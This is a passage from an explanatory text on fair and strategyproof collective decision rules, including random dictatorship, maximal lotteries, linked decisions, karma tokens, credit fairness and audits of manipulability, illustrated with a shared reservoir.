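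The theorem does depend on allowing stakeholders to be almost indifferent between two plans. Suppose utilities come only in quarters from 0 to 1, and two stakeholders rank three plans in opposite orders. Dutta and colleagues describe a strategyproof rule that can give the middle plan a 20% chance and each favourite 40% if both stakeholders value the middle plan at 1/2 or more. If both value it at 3/4, each expects 0.55, compared with 0.5 under random dictatorship and 0.75 if the middle plan were chosen for certain. As the steps between possible utilities get smaller, the middle plan's chance under such rules shrinks toward zero.

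### What random dictatorship guarantees and what it misses

With k stakeholders, equal chances and no utilities below zero, random dictatorship secures at least 1/k of the best possible total. Let x be the plan with the highest total. The operator draws stakeholder i with probability 1/k, and i then gets its favourite plan, which is worth at least vᵢ(x) to it. The other draws can't take it below zero, so it expects at least vᵢ(x)/k. Adding this up over all the stakeholders gives

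expected total ≥ (v₁(x) + … + vₖ(x))/k.

The reservoir does far better than this bound, with 15 out of 16, but in some cases the bound is nearly exact. The same factor of k also limits strategyproof methods of training a model on several people's feedback.

Suppose each of three stakeholders favours a different plan, worth 10 to it and 0 to the others, and a fourth plan is worth 9 to everyone. Random dictatorship never picks the fourth plan, because it is nobody's favourite. The lottery's expected total is therefore 10, while the fourth plan would give 27. If a plan were worth −10 instead of 0 to the stakeholders who didn't choose it, the lottery's expected total would be −10, which is why the guarantee holds only if utilities can't be negative.

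This looks even stranger in a larger group. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters, each with a different favourite, who all rank the same plan second. Random dictatorship gives that plan no chance of being chosen.

The three stakeholders could agree to name the fourth plan, which would raise each one's expected utility from 3.33 to 9. But if the other two keep the agreement, the City can name its own plan and expect 10/3 + 2 × 9/3 = 9.33. If all three reason this way, each names its own plan and expected utility falls back to 3.33.

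Each plan that the lottery can pick is Pareto-efficient, but the lottery itself isn't, because all three stakeholders would rather have the compromise for certain. Gibbard proved that, with at least three plans, a strategyproof rule whose lotteries are always Pareto-efficient must be an ordinary dictatorship. His argument works for unequal chances too. Suppose the City's chance is 1/3 and it values a compromise 0.4 times as much as its favourite, while the others share a rival favourite and value the compromise 0.7 times as much as that. The lottery's expected value is 1/3 for the City and 2/3 for the others, so everyone prefers the compromise.

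The operator could offer a compromise first and hold the lottery only if a stakeholder refuses. Suppose it offers the steady release with a short spring pulse, which is worth 5 to the City. The City should refuse, because the lottery is worth 5.33 to it. But if the Farms' favourite were the flood pulse, the lottery would be worth only 3.33 to the City, and it should accept. Making an offer first can get a good compromise adopted, but stakeholders need to know something about one another's preferences to answer it well.

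### Maximal lotteries

Another approach is to follow the majority where there is a clear winner and use chance only where there isn't. A *Condorcet winner* is a plan that beats every other plan in a pairwise majority vote. A *maximal lottery* extends this idea to profiles without such a plan. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) explains it as a game in which two players each choose a lottery over the plans. Each player draws a plan from their lottery, and the stakeholders compare the two. A lottery is maximal if, on average, at least half of the stakeholders side with its plan, whatever lottery the opponent chooses. (If both players draw the same plan, each gets half.)

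According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras first considered these lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984. An operator can compute one efficiently by linear programming. There is exactly one such lottery when the number of stakeholders is odd and their rankings have no ties.

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) gives an example with 900 voters in three equal groups, who rank the plans 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-3-1. Plan 1 is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always picks it, while random dictatorship would pick plan 2 a third of the time. The maximal lottery also picks the compromise worth 9 to everyone, since two of the three stakeholders prefer it to any given rival. However, the method uses only rankings, so it would pick the compromise even if that plan were worth 1 to each stakeholder and the total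 fell to 3.

The reservoir's majorities form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives each plan a 1/3 chance, just as random dictatorship does. But the City can now gain by lying. If it ranks the steady release first and hold second, the steady release beats both other plans and wins outright, which gives the City 6 instead of 5.33. The other two have no reason to do the same:

| | Expected utility if honest | If it ranks its second choice first |
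|---|---|---|
| City | 5.33 | 6 |
| Farms | 5 | 5 |
| Fishery | 4.67 | 4 |

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, asks which stakeholders would stay honest under rules that leave less to chance. One of his rules picks a plan outright if all but a set number of stakeholders rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. With three stakeholders and one allowed dissenter, the table above also applies to this rule. A stakeholder whose scores run from 0 to 10 has no reason to lie if its second choice is worth 5 or less. The Farms and the Fishery meet this condition, but the City doesn't.

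Lederer finds that rules that always pick a Condorcet winner are harder to make strategyproof. With three plans, such a rule can be strategyproof for stakeholders who value their middle plan exactly halfway between the other two, as the Farms do. With four or more plans, no such rule is strategyproof, even if the operator assumes only one set of utilities for each ranking. He also shows that when stakeholders may be almost indifferent between their top two plans, a strategyproof rule that avoids Pareto-inefficient plans can't be much more decisive than random dictatorship. For example, it can't guarantee much more than a 2/3 chance to a plan that two out of three stakeholders rank first.

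If the operator knows that a Condorcet winner always exists, it can choose that plan, and no stakeholder can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose hold wins, but the City prefers the steady release. A majority prefers hold to the steady release even without counting the City, so no false report from the City can make the steady release the Condorcet winner. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) shows that with an odd number of stakeholders, this result doesn't extend much further. If the operator must also allow for enough profiles without a Condorcet winner, the only strategyproof rules that leave every plan attainable are random dictatorships.

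Maximal lotteries resist tampering with the list of plans. If an engineer adds the late flood pulse that everyone ranks just below the original, the copy has zero probability of being chosen and the other three plans keep 1/3 each. Under the Borda count, adding the same copy made the original flood pulse win. Maximal lotteries also satisfy population-consistency, which means that if two separate groups would each get the same lottery, the combined group would get it too. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that no non-probabilistic rule both satisfies this condition and resists copies.

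### Running a resource by chance

An equal-chance draw gives the operator a simple answer to a charge of favouritism. Under the highest-total rule, the Fishery knows that honest reports will leave it with nothing. Under random dictatorship, it has a 1/3 chance of its favourite plan and a 1/3 chance of a plan worth 4 to it.

After the draw, though, one stakeholder still gets its worst plan, so a lottery does little for an operator that cares about actual outcomes rather than expected ones. Equal chances also depend on who counts as a stakeholder. If the Farms register as two users, they have two chances out of four, and their expected utility rises from 5 to 6.25.

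Gibbard calls all the mixtures his theorem allows "grossly defective" ways to make community decisions. That seems too harsh for a choice like the reservoir's, where the majority preferences form a cycle and the lottery gives up only one point out of 16. His judgment is easier to accept when one user out of a hundred wants to drain the reservoir permanently. Random dictatorship gives that user a 1% chance of making the decision. If the operator repeats the draw every year for fifty years, it has about a 40% chance of draining the reservoir at some point.

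The operator can deal with this by removing irreversible or dangerous plans before it asks for reports. Random dictatorship over the remaining plans is still strategyproof, as long as the cut doesn't depend on the reports. But if the operator removes whatever plan most stakeholders rank last, a stakeholder may gain by falsely ranking a rival plan last.

Stakeholders also have to accept the result of the draw. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a remark that nothing could be fairer than a maximal lottery, but that public opinion must be consulted, "and perhaps educated", before anyone uses one. Acceptance is difficult partly because a single result can't show whether the draw was fair. An operator that prefers the steady release could keep drawing in private until the draw picks the Farms, and the City would see only a plan that had a 1/3 chance in a fair draw.

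A public procedure can prevent this. After everyone has reported a favourite plan, each stakeholder seals a 0, 1 or 2 in an envelope. The operator opens all three envelopes in front of them, adds up the numbers and divides by 3. A remainder of 0 selects the City, 1 the Farms and 2 the Fishery. If even one stakeholder picks its number at random and keeps it secret until the opening, each remainder is equally likely, whatever the others have written. The Fishery can therefore make the draw fair by rolling a die to pick its number, without having to trust the operator or the other stakeholders.

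## Making many decisions over time

A lottery gives the Fishery the same chance of its favourite plan whether the coming season matters a lot to it or hardly at all. An operator that decides every month can take such differences into account without charging anyone, by letting stakeholders give up influence in months that matter little to them in return for influence in months that matter more. Everyone would like to call every month important, so the operator has to limit how often they can do it.

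### Two decisions at once

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions (Extended Version)* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) begins with two people and two options. Suppose the operator must either hold or release water in May, and again in June. Each month, the City and the Farms both prefer one plan to the other by 1 or 2 points, and each side's four possible preferences are equally likely. The operator wants the plan with the higher total and tosses a coin if the totals are equal.

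If there were only one month, both stakeholders would always claim a strength of 2. The operator would learn which plan each one preferred but not how strongly, so it would toss a coin whenever they disagreed.

With two months, the operator can require each stakeholder to label one month "strong" and the other "mild". Suppose the City prefers holding by 2 points in May and 1 in June, while the Farms prefer releasing by 1 point in May and 2 in June. Separate coin tosses might produce a release in May and a hold in June, although both stakeholders would prefer the reverse. Under the linked procedure, the City labels May "strong", the Farms label June "strong", and each gets its way in the month it cares about more.

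A stakeholder whose preferences are equally strong in both months has to mislabel one of them, so the operator still sometimes picks the wrong plan. When the stakeholders disagree and one cares more than the other, separate votes pick the wrong plan half the time. Linking the two months reduces this to a quarter of the time.

### Linking many decisions

The main version of the paper, *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005), extends this to almost any repeated decision. For K decisions, the procedure has four steps:

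1. The operator picks a target rule, which is the rule it would use if it knew everyone's preferences. The rule must be efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would raise one stakeholder's expected utility without lowering another's.
2. For each stakeholder, the operator works out how often each possible preference should occur. A preference with probability 1/4 should occur in about K/4 of the decisions.
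3. Each stakeholder announces a preference for every decision, and must use each possible preference exactly as often as step 2 allows.
4. The operator applies the target rule to each decision as if the announcements were true.

Stakeholders have a reason to be honest because the target rule is efficient. Suppose the City announces mild need in a month when its need is strong, and strong need in a month when its need is mild. The others face the same mix of announcements as before, so their expected utilities don't change. If the City gained from this swap, the operator could have built the same swap into the target rule, helping the City and hurting nobody, so the rule wouldn't have been efficient.

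Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that an equilibrium always exists in which everyone is as truthful as the quotas allow. As K grows, the average result per decision in every equilibrium approaches what the target rule would achieve with full information. A stakeholder that is as truthful as possible also gets nearly its target utility, whatever strategies the others use. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that the original definition of "as truthful as possible" limited the number of lies too tightly. The theorem holds with a looser limit, and the share of false announcements still shrinks to zero.

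With three or more stakeholders, some could coordinate their announcements against another. For instance, the Farms and the Fishery might both claim strong need mainly in the months when the City does. The operator therefore checks whether each group's announcements coincide with the others' about as often as they would if their needs were independent. If the frequencies differ too much from that, the operator replaces the announcements of the smallest group responsible with random ones.

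### A year at the reservoir

Suppose the City wants the operator to hold the water every month and the Farms want it released. In any month, each stakeholder has a strong need with probability 1/4, independently of the other's need and of its own needs in other months. Getting its way is worth 5 points to a stakeholder in a month of strong need and 1 point in any other month. Under the target rule, the operator sides with whichever stakeholder has the stronger need and tosses a coin if their needs are equal.

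Without quotas, both stakeholders would claim strong need every month, and the operator would toss a coin in each of the twelve months. The quota requires each stakeholder to claim strong need in exactly three months.

| Procedure | Expected points per year for each stakeholder |
|---|---|
| A coin toss every month | 12 |
| Three strong claims each | 15.3 |
| Target rule with needs known | 16.5 |

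In this example, the City's best strategy is the same whatever the Farms do. A strong claim raises the City's chance of winning a month from 1/2 to 1 if the Farms make a mild claim, and from 0 to 1/2 if they make a strong one. The gain is 1/2 either way, so the City should make its strong claims in the months it values most. The general theorem guarantees only an equilibrium, because under other target rules the value of a claim can depend on what others announce.

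Under the quotas, each stakeholder gets 1.2 points less than the target, because a stakeholder has exactly three months of strong need in only about 26% of years. The City has to call two strong months mild in a year with five, and two mild months strong in a year with one. On average, each stakeholder misdescribes about 1.2 months out of 12, or 10%. If the operator instead linked ten years of decisions and allowed 30 strong claims, the average would be about 3.8 months out of 120, or 3%. The share of months that stakeholders are forced to misdescribe shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. For bargaining between two people, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a richer mechanism whose losses shrink exponentially.

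These figures assume the stakeholders know all twelve months' needs when they make their claims. If they learn their needs month by month, the City might use its last claim in August and then face an emergency in October. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the results still approach the target if there are enough decisions and the stakeholders care almost as much about later months as about earlier ones.

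The result also depends on assumptions that a reservoir may not satisfy. One is that stakeholders' needs are independent of each other. If a drought gave the City and the Farms strong needs in the same three months, every month would be a tie and each would expect 12 points, as before. Another is that the utilities of separate decisions add up. But water held in May is still available in June, so one month's decision affects the value of the next. The operator may be able to reduce this problem by linking smaller decisions, such as who gets priority for pumping on a particular day.

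The operator must also know how often each stakeholder's needs are strong. If it asked them, each would have a reason to exaggerate. If the City persuaded the operator to allow it six strong claims and the Farms only three, the City would win 7.5 months a year on average instead of 6.

### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a scheme in 2002 that doesn't require the operator to know these frequencies. Stakeholders make a series of yes-or-no decisions by majority vote. They get one vote for each decision and can save it for a later one.

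Suppose May is worth 1 point to the City and June is worth 5, while May is worth 5 to the Farms and June is worth 1. If the City saves its May vote, the Farms win May by one vote to none, and the City wins June by two votes to one. Each gets 5 points, compared with an average of 3 if a coin toss decided each month.

Choosing when to save a vote is hard because the City has to decide in May, before it knows how much June will matter. If the Farms save a vote too, the City's saved vote will only produce a tie. The Farms can't borrow a vote from June if May is unusually important. According to Jackson and Sonnenschein, Casella showed that storable votes make everyone better off than separate votes in some cases, but the scheme has many equilibria and it isn't clear that it always helps.

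They also report that in experiments by Casella and Thomas Palfrey in 2003, participants spent their votes well enough to produce some gains over standard voting. This suggests that people can benefit from the scheme without working out an exact strategy.

Linking can be seen as a stricter version of this scheme. In the twelve-month example, each stakeholder has three heavy votes and nine light ones, and must use exactly one each month, so it can't combine votes on a single decision. Jackson and Sonnenschein argue that this restriction makes the best strategy easier to find and the results more efficient.

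### Tokens and karma

An artificial currency is another way to ration influence. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a priority lane with room for half of the drivers who want to use it. On each of two days, a driver's trip is urgent with probability 1/2. Each driver gets one token to use on either day. If too many drivers offer their tokens on the same day, a lottery decides who gets in, and only the winners give up their tokens.

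Suppose a driver whose trip isn't urgent on the first day expects nobody else to use a token that day. Using the token now guarantees access to the lane. Waiting means competing with everyone on the second day, with a 1/2 chance of getting in. If the lane is worth 1 on an ordinary trip and 5 on an urgent one, waiting is worth (1 + 5)/4 = 1.5, so the driver should wait even in this case, which is the worst one for waiting. If an urgent trip is worth only 2, waiting is worth 0.75, and the driver should use the token now. Using the token on the first day only if the trip is urgent is a dominant strategy if urgent trips are worth more than three times as much as ordinary ones. Otherwise, it is still an equilibrium.

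A fixed supply of tokens doesn't suit a resource that people will share indefinitely, and someone who spends too much early on can't recover. A *karma economy* solves this by recycling the tokens. Users can't buy tokens or trade them. In each round:

1. Users bid tokens for the available slots, up to the number they hold.
2. The highest bidders get the slots.
3. Each winner pays the *clearing bid*, which is the lowest winning bid.
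4. The operator returns all the tokens it has collected to the users, either equally or according to fixed rights of access.

Suppose the reservoir has two pumping slots a day, and the City, the Farms and the Fishery start with 12 tokens each. They bid 6, 3 and 2. The City and the Farms win and pay 3 each, and the operator returns 2 tokens to everyone. The City and the Farms now have 11 tokens each, and the Fishery has 14. The Fishery gets no slot today, but it has more tokens than the others to bid on a day when a slot matters more to it.

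Feeding America, a US network of food banks, allocates donated food in a similar way. Food banks bid "shares" for donations, and the system redistributes the shares at the end of each day according to how many clients each food bank serves. Elokda and colleagues note that food banks spend only a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for when other donations are scarce.

#### What is proved about karma

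In the reservoir example, the Farms could have paid less and still won, because any bid above 2 was enough. The theory of karma economies largely avoids this problem by assuming a population so large that one user's bid hardly affects the clearing bid. Each user then only has to decide how often to buy a slot at each level of urgency, without spending more tokens on average than it receives. A *karma equilibrium* is a set of stable clearing bids at which everyone's choices fit the available slots and everyone's tokens balance.

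Such an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose most users mainly want morning slots, and a few want only evening slots. If an evening slot costs less than a user's share of the returned tokens, those few can buy one every day and still accumulate tokens, so the economy never reaches equilibrium.

A karma economy is meant to maximize the Nash product of users' long-run gains over having no slots. Elokda and colleagues prove that the allocation with the highest product is a karma equilibrium for problems they call "Nash-balanced". A problem is Nash-balanced, for example, when slots are so scarce that the best allocation gives users slots only at their own highest level of urgency. In their example of an unbalanced problem, maximizing the product requires giving some users more than an equal share of a single resource. Karma with equal rights can't do this, because the other users would overstate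 how often they had urgent needs.

An ordinary bid is neither true nor false, so it is only clear what honesty means if software bids for the users. Users first tell the software their values and how often their needs are urgent, then report their current urgency each day. Honest reporting is approximately Bayesian incentive-compatible for Nash-balanced problems with large populations, but this offers little reassurance to an operator with three stakeholders.

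The Nash product removes one reason to exaggerate, since it doesn't depend on the scale of each user's values. Elokda and colleagues calculated outcomes for 9,000 commuters with four patterns of urgency that had the same average. When they maximized the total reward, commuters with constant urgency never got into the priority lane, because somebody else always had a more urgent trip. When they maximized the Nash product, those commuters gave up some of the most popular departure times in return for more of the others.

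### Getting back what you lent

Karma tokens record how much each user has taken. When stakeholders contribute parts of a shared resource, the operator may also want to record who has lent to whom. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies a pool to which each user contributes a fixed amount every round. A user's demand changes from round to round. Each unit up to that demand is worth 1 point to the user, and any beyond it are worth nothing.

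Suppose the City, the Farms and the Fishery each contribute one unit of water a month. The City and the Farms want 2 units every month. The Fishery wants nothing for two months and then wants 6.

One standard rule, *static max-min fairness*, raises the lowest share as far as possible each month and ignores earlier months. The City and the Farms get 1.5 units each in the first two months. In the third month, everyone gets 1. The City and the Farms end up with 4 units each and the Fishery with 1, although each wanted 6 over the three months. The rule is strategyproof and efficient, and nobody would have done better alone, but the Fishery never gets back the two units it lent.

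*Credit fairness* requires a ledger that prevents this. Lending can earn credits and borrowing can use them up, but the total number of credits never grows. A user whose lending gives the others more than they contributed must earn at least one credit for each extra unit. A user's entitlement is their contribution plus their credits, or minus their debts. No user may receive more than their entitlement while another who wants more water has received less than theirs.

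Zahedi and Freeman's mechanism, LendRecoup, first meets demand up to these entitlements and then gives any surplus to the users who have received the least so far relative to their contributions. In the example, the Fishery enters the third month with two credits and gets all three units, so everyone ends up with three.

The ledger creates a new reason to lie, because a stakeholder can collect credits by pretending not to need water. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can be credit-fair, efficient and strategyproof if it treats all users alike. Their proof uses a five-month example, in which each stakeholder again contributes one unit a month:

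| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's demand | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Farms' demand | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fishery's demand | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| City's water if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| City's water if it reports 0 in month 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Together, credit fairness, efficiency and equal treatment determine these allocations. The City gives up 1 unit in the first month, which earns it a credit and puts the Farms deeper in debt. The City then gets an extra half unit in the second month and 1 extra unit in the fifth, so its total rises from 4 to 4.5.

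A rule can satisfy any two of the three properties. Static max-min fairness satisfies all but credit fairness, and LendRecoup satisfies all but strategyproofness. Letting everyone keep only their own contribution is credit-fair and strategyproof but wastes water. Under LendRecoup, no one can gain in the current month by misreporting that month's demand, but this deters only stakeholders who ignore the future.

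Zahedi and Freeman simulated 50 users over 500 rounds and repeated this 50 times, using records of 2011 requests for processor time on a Google computing cluster. They set each user's contribution equal to its average demand. They compared LendRecoup with static max-min fairness and two rules that favour users who have received less in the past. One of these rules is called Karma, but it works differently from the bidding system above.

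| Rule | Nash welfare (no sharing = 1) | Users worse off than without sharing | Worst-off user compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static max-min | 1.017 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Dynamic max-min | 1.019 | 35.8% | 0.42 |
| Karma | 1.019 | 36.5% | 0.41 |
| LendRecoup | 1.018 | 0% | 0.26 |

The last column measures utility relative to contributions, and higher values mean more equality. Dynamic max-min and Karma produced more equal results than LendRecoup, but they left over a third of users worse off than if they had kept their own resources. These losses were small, at most about 4%. The simulation assumed the recorded demands were honest, so it doesn't show whether users would hide their needs to build up credit.

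### Stakeholders who disagree about facts

Stakeholders may also make different predictions, such as when the City expects a drought and the Farms expect rain. Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't allow for this, because his theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) examine what a Pareto-efficient agent should do when its stakeholders disagree about the facts.

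In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

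0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both prefer this policy in advance, although it amounts to a bet on the cake's colour.

A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can't carry out this policy. With equal weights, giving the whole cake to either person scores 0.5 × 30 = 15, and splitting it scores 20, so the robot always splits it. Other fixed weights might make the robot favour Alice or Bob, but it would favour the same person whatever the colour.

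To see what an efficient agent does instead, suppose it chooses its whole policy before it observes anything. It maximizes w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are the stakeholders' expected utilities according to their own beliefs. Each expected utility is a sum over possible observations, in which stakeholder i multiplies the utility it expects after observation o by the probability Pᵢ(o) that it gave to o. The agent can choose a separate action for each observation, so after seeing o it should maximize

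w₁P₁(o) × E₁[utility given o] + w₂P₂(o) × E₂[utility given o].

If the robot starts with weights of 0.5 each and sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. This gives 0.45 and 0.05, which become 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob.

Critch and Russell prove that an agent following any Pareto-efficient policy evaluates each stakeholder's interests using that stakeholder's own beliefs, and shifts weight towards whoever predicted the observations better. This holds for any number of observations. If all the stakeholders have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

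Over many decisions, even modest disagreements about the forecast can shift the weights a lot. Suppose the operator serves only the City and the Farms, and their original scores don't depend on the weather. The City thinks each month has a 60% chance of being dry, and the Farms think 40%. At first, the operator chooses the steady release, which has a weighted score of 8 against 5 for hold. After eight dry months and four wet ones, the City's weight has risen from 0.5 to about 0.84, and the operator chooses hold, by 8.4 to 6.7. The Farms have lost the water because their forecast was worse, although they need it as much as before.

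### Agreement based on contradictory beliefs

Alice and Bob both accept the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity* and argued that it shouldn't carry the same weight as agreement based on shared beliefs. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the cake's colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. If the true probability of red is p, Alice can expect 30p from the bet and Bob 30(1 − p), so at least one of them can expect no more than 15, which is less than the 20 each would get from splitting the cake.

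Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that the agent should have to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They showed that an agent meeting this weaker requirement can average people's beliefs and separately add up their utilities with fixed weights. A robot that did this for Alice and Bob, with equal weights, would put the chance of red at 50% and split the cake.

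Critch and Russell justify the bet by arguing that people may refuse to share an agent that ignores their beliefs. For example, two countries might build separate AI systems and race each other if each expects to do better with its own. But this argument works only if the loser accepts the result. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them after the agent has settled the bets.

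The theorem also assumes that the stakeholders know one another's starting beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Alice might become less confident when she learns how sure Bob is. She prefers the bet to half a cake only if she thinks the chance of red is above 2/3. If they talked and both settled on 50%, each would expect only 15 from the bet and would prefer to split the cake.

If the robot has to ask Alice and Bob for their beliefs, they may have a reason to lie about those too. Suppose Bob is honest, but Alice says that the chance of red is 54% instead of 90%. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.10), or about 0.84, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls to 0.46/(0.46 + 0.90), or about 0.34, just above the 1/3 she needs for the robot to split the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her own beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 =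 29, while Bob expects 18, less than the 20 he would get if the robot always split the cake. If Bob understates his confidence in the same way, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour, and each of them gets 20.

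## Testing a rule and accepting weaker guarantees

Stakeholders can sometimes gain by lying under LendRecoup, or when a robot shifts weight toward whoever forecasts better. An operator may still prefer such a rule to a strategyproof one like random dictatorship. Before adopting it, the operator can check how often lying would help, how much the liar would gain and how much the others would lose.

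### Auditing a rule

The check has three steps:

1. List the profiles that could plausibly arise, with a rough probability for each if there is evidence for one.
2. For each profile, find the honest result. Then take one stakeholder at a time and try every other report it could submit while the others stay honest.
3. Whenever a false report gets its sender a better outcome, record the gain and the effect on everyone else.

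The Nitzan–Kelly index is the share of preference profiles in which a voter can gain by lying. According to *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026), researchers measure it using real election data, assumed distributions of preferences or, for small groups, a check of every profile.

Under plurality voting, with ties broken in the order hold, steady release, flood pulse, a stakeholder can gain by lying only when all three stakeholders have different favourites. Their favourites all differ in 48 of the 216 possible profiles.

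Hold wins the tie-break in those 48 profiles. The stakeholder that favours the steady release can make the flood pulse win by voting for it, and the stakeholder that favours the flood pulse can do the same for the steady release. Either one gains from this lie if it ranks hold last. In 12 of the 48 profiles, both rank hold second, so neither has a reason to lie. In the other 36, or 17% of all 216 profiles, at least one of them gains by lying.

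This figure understates the risk for the reservoir because it treats all profiles as equally likely, including many in which two stakeholders already agree. The operator probably knows each stakeholder's favourite plan and is unsure only about the second choices. If so, only 8 profiles are possible, and a stakeholder can gain by lying in 6 of them.

The harm from lying matters as well as the frequency. Suppose every stakeholder values its plans at 10, 5 and 0, and all 216 profiles are equally likely. The same audit can then compare plurality with the Borda count:

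| | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles in which a lie pays | 36 | 51 |
| Average total if everyone is honest | 21.7 | 22.5 |
| Average total if one stakeholder lies wherever it pays | 22.4 | 21.8 |

The Borda count does better than plurality when everyone is honest, but worse when stakeholders lie whenever they can gain from it. Under plurality, every profitable lie replaces hold with a plan that two of the three stakeholders prefer. Under the Borda count, honest rankings already select a plan with the highest total on these scores, so a lie can't raise the total, and in 30 of the 51 profiles it lowers the total by 5 points.

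Testing one changed report at a time can miss what happens when several stakeholders lie. In 12 of plurality's 36 profiles, the supporters of the steady release and the flood pulse both rank hold last. If each votes for the other's favourite, the result is another three-way tie and hold wins. The operator should also test combinations of lies, at least for stakeholders likely to have the same idea.

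Larger audits use random samples of profiles. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) tested four rules that divide a budget among projects according to which ones each voter approves. All four frequently gave at least one voter a reason to lie, and an egalitarian rule and one based on the Nash product almost always did. Under the egalitarian rule, voters could gain by approving only the projects they liked that would otherwise get no money, leaving others to support the rest. The paper attributes the high frequencies to fair rules guaranteeing each voter some influence, which the voter can then misuse. The gains were sometimes large, with an incentive ratio of 37 in one profile.

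### How hard a lie is to find

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe in practice if finding a lie that helps the voter took too much computation. They constructed a rule for which this problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Bartholdi and James Orlin then proved the same for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the plan with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the voters' next choices. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) describes the single transferable vote as one of very few rules that are this hard for even a single voter to manipulate.

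This gives the reservoir's operator no protection. The difficulty grows with the number of plans, and with three plans a stakeholder has only five false rankings to try. Even ten plans allow only about 3.6 million, which a computer can check quickly if the stakeholder knows the other reports.

Hardness results also concern the worst case, so a rule can be NP-hard to manipulate because of a few intricate profiles even if a profitable lie is easy to find in most others. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, argued for testing this by experiment, and his results increased his doubts that complexity is a barrier at all. However, *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) cautions that many of the theorems suggesting that manipulation is easy are narrow in scope, and that correlations between votes may make manipulation very different in practice.

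Stakeholders don't have to do the calculations themselves. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* that once an expert has written software that works out what to report, large numbers of people can run copies of it, including those who would never have worked out a strategy on their own.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well software can do this without seeing the other ballots. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to vote strategically under eight voting methods. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network knew its own utilities and one kind of polling information, such as how many voters put each candidate first or which candidate a majority prefers in each pair. It then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers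 measured its profit as

(expected utility after its report − expected utility after an honest report) ÷ (utility of its best candidate − utility of its worst).

They repeated the test with three ways of generating preferences at random. In two of these, large enough networks given only the pairwise majorities learned to gain by lying under all eight methods, although the size of the gain varied greatly. The Borda count was especially easy to exploit, even for small networks. Nanson's method, one of the eight, repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Finding a successful lie under this method is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks still learned to gain by lying.

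Instant runoff, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, was much harder for neural networks with limited information to manipulate than for an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot. The most resistant methods overall were Minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the weakest majority in each cycle. Neither helps much at the reservoir, where every plan loses one pairwise vote by two to one, so both methods would declare a three-way tie. The experiments also allowed only one voter to lie, and Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone does.

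A cautious stakeholder may want to know that its lie can't backfire. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) examines how many of the others' reports a voter must know to be sure of this under rules such as the median. With an odd number n of voters, the median requires at least (n + 1)/2, the highest possible for a large class of similar rules. With three stakeholders, this means both of the others. For example, the Fishery with two peaks could lower the median from 30 to 20 by reporting 0. But if it knows only the City's ideal of 20 and the Farms turn out to want 80, the lie gets it 20 when an honest report would have got it 70, its favourite level. By another measure, the number of preferences that could ever make a lie beneficial, the median is among the most manipulable rules in its class.

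### How rare profitable lies can be

A rule could in principle give a stakeholder a reason to lie in just one profile out of billions. Several theorems show that this is possible only for rules close to a strategyproof one. They assume that each stakeholder is equally likely to have any ranking. The distance ε between two rules is the share of profiles in which they pick different plans.

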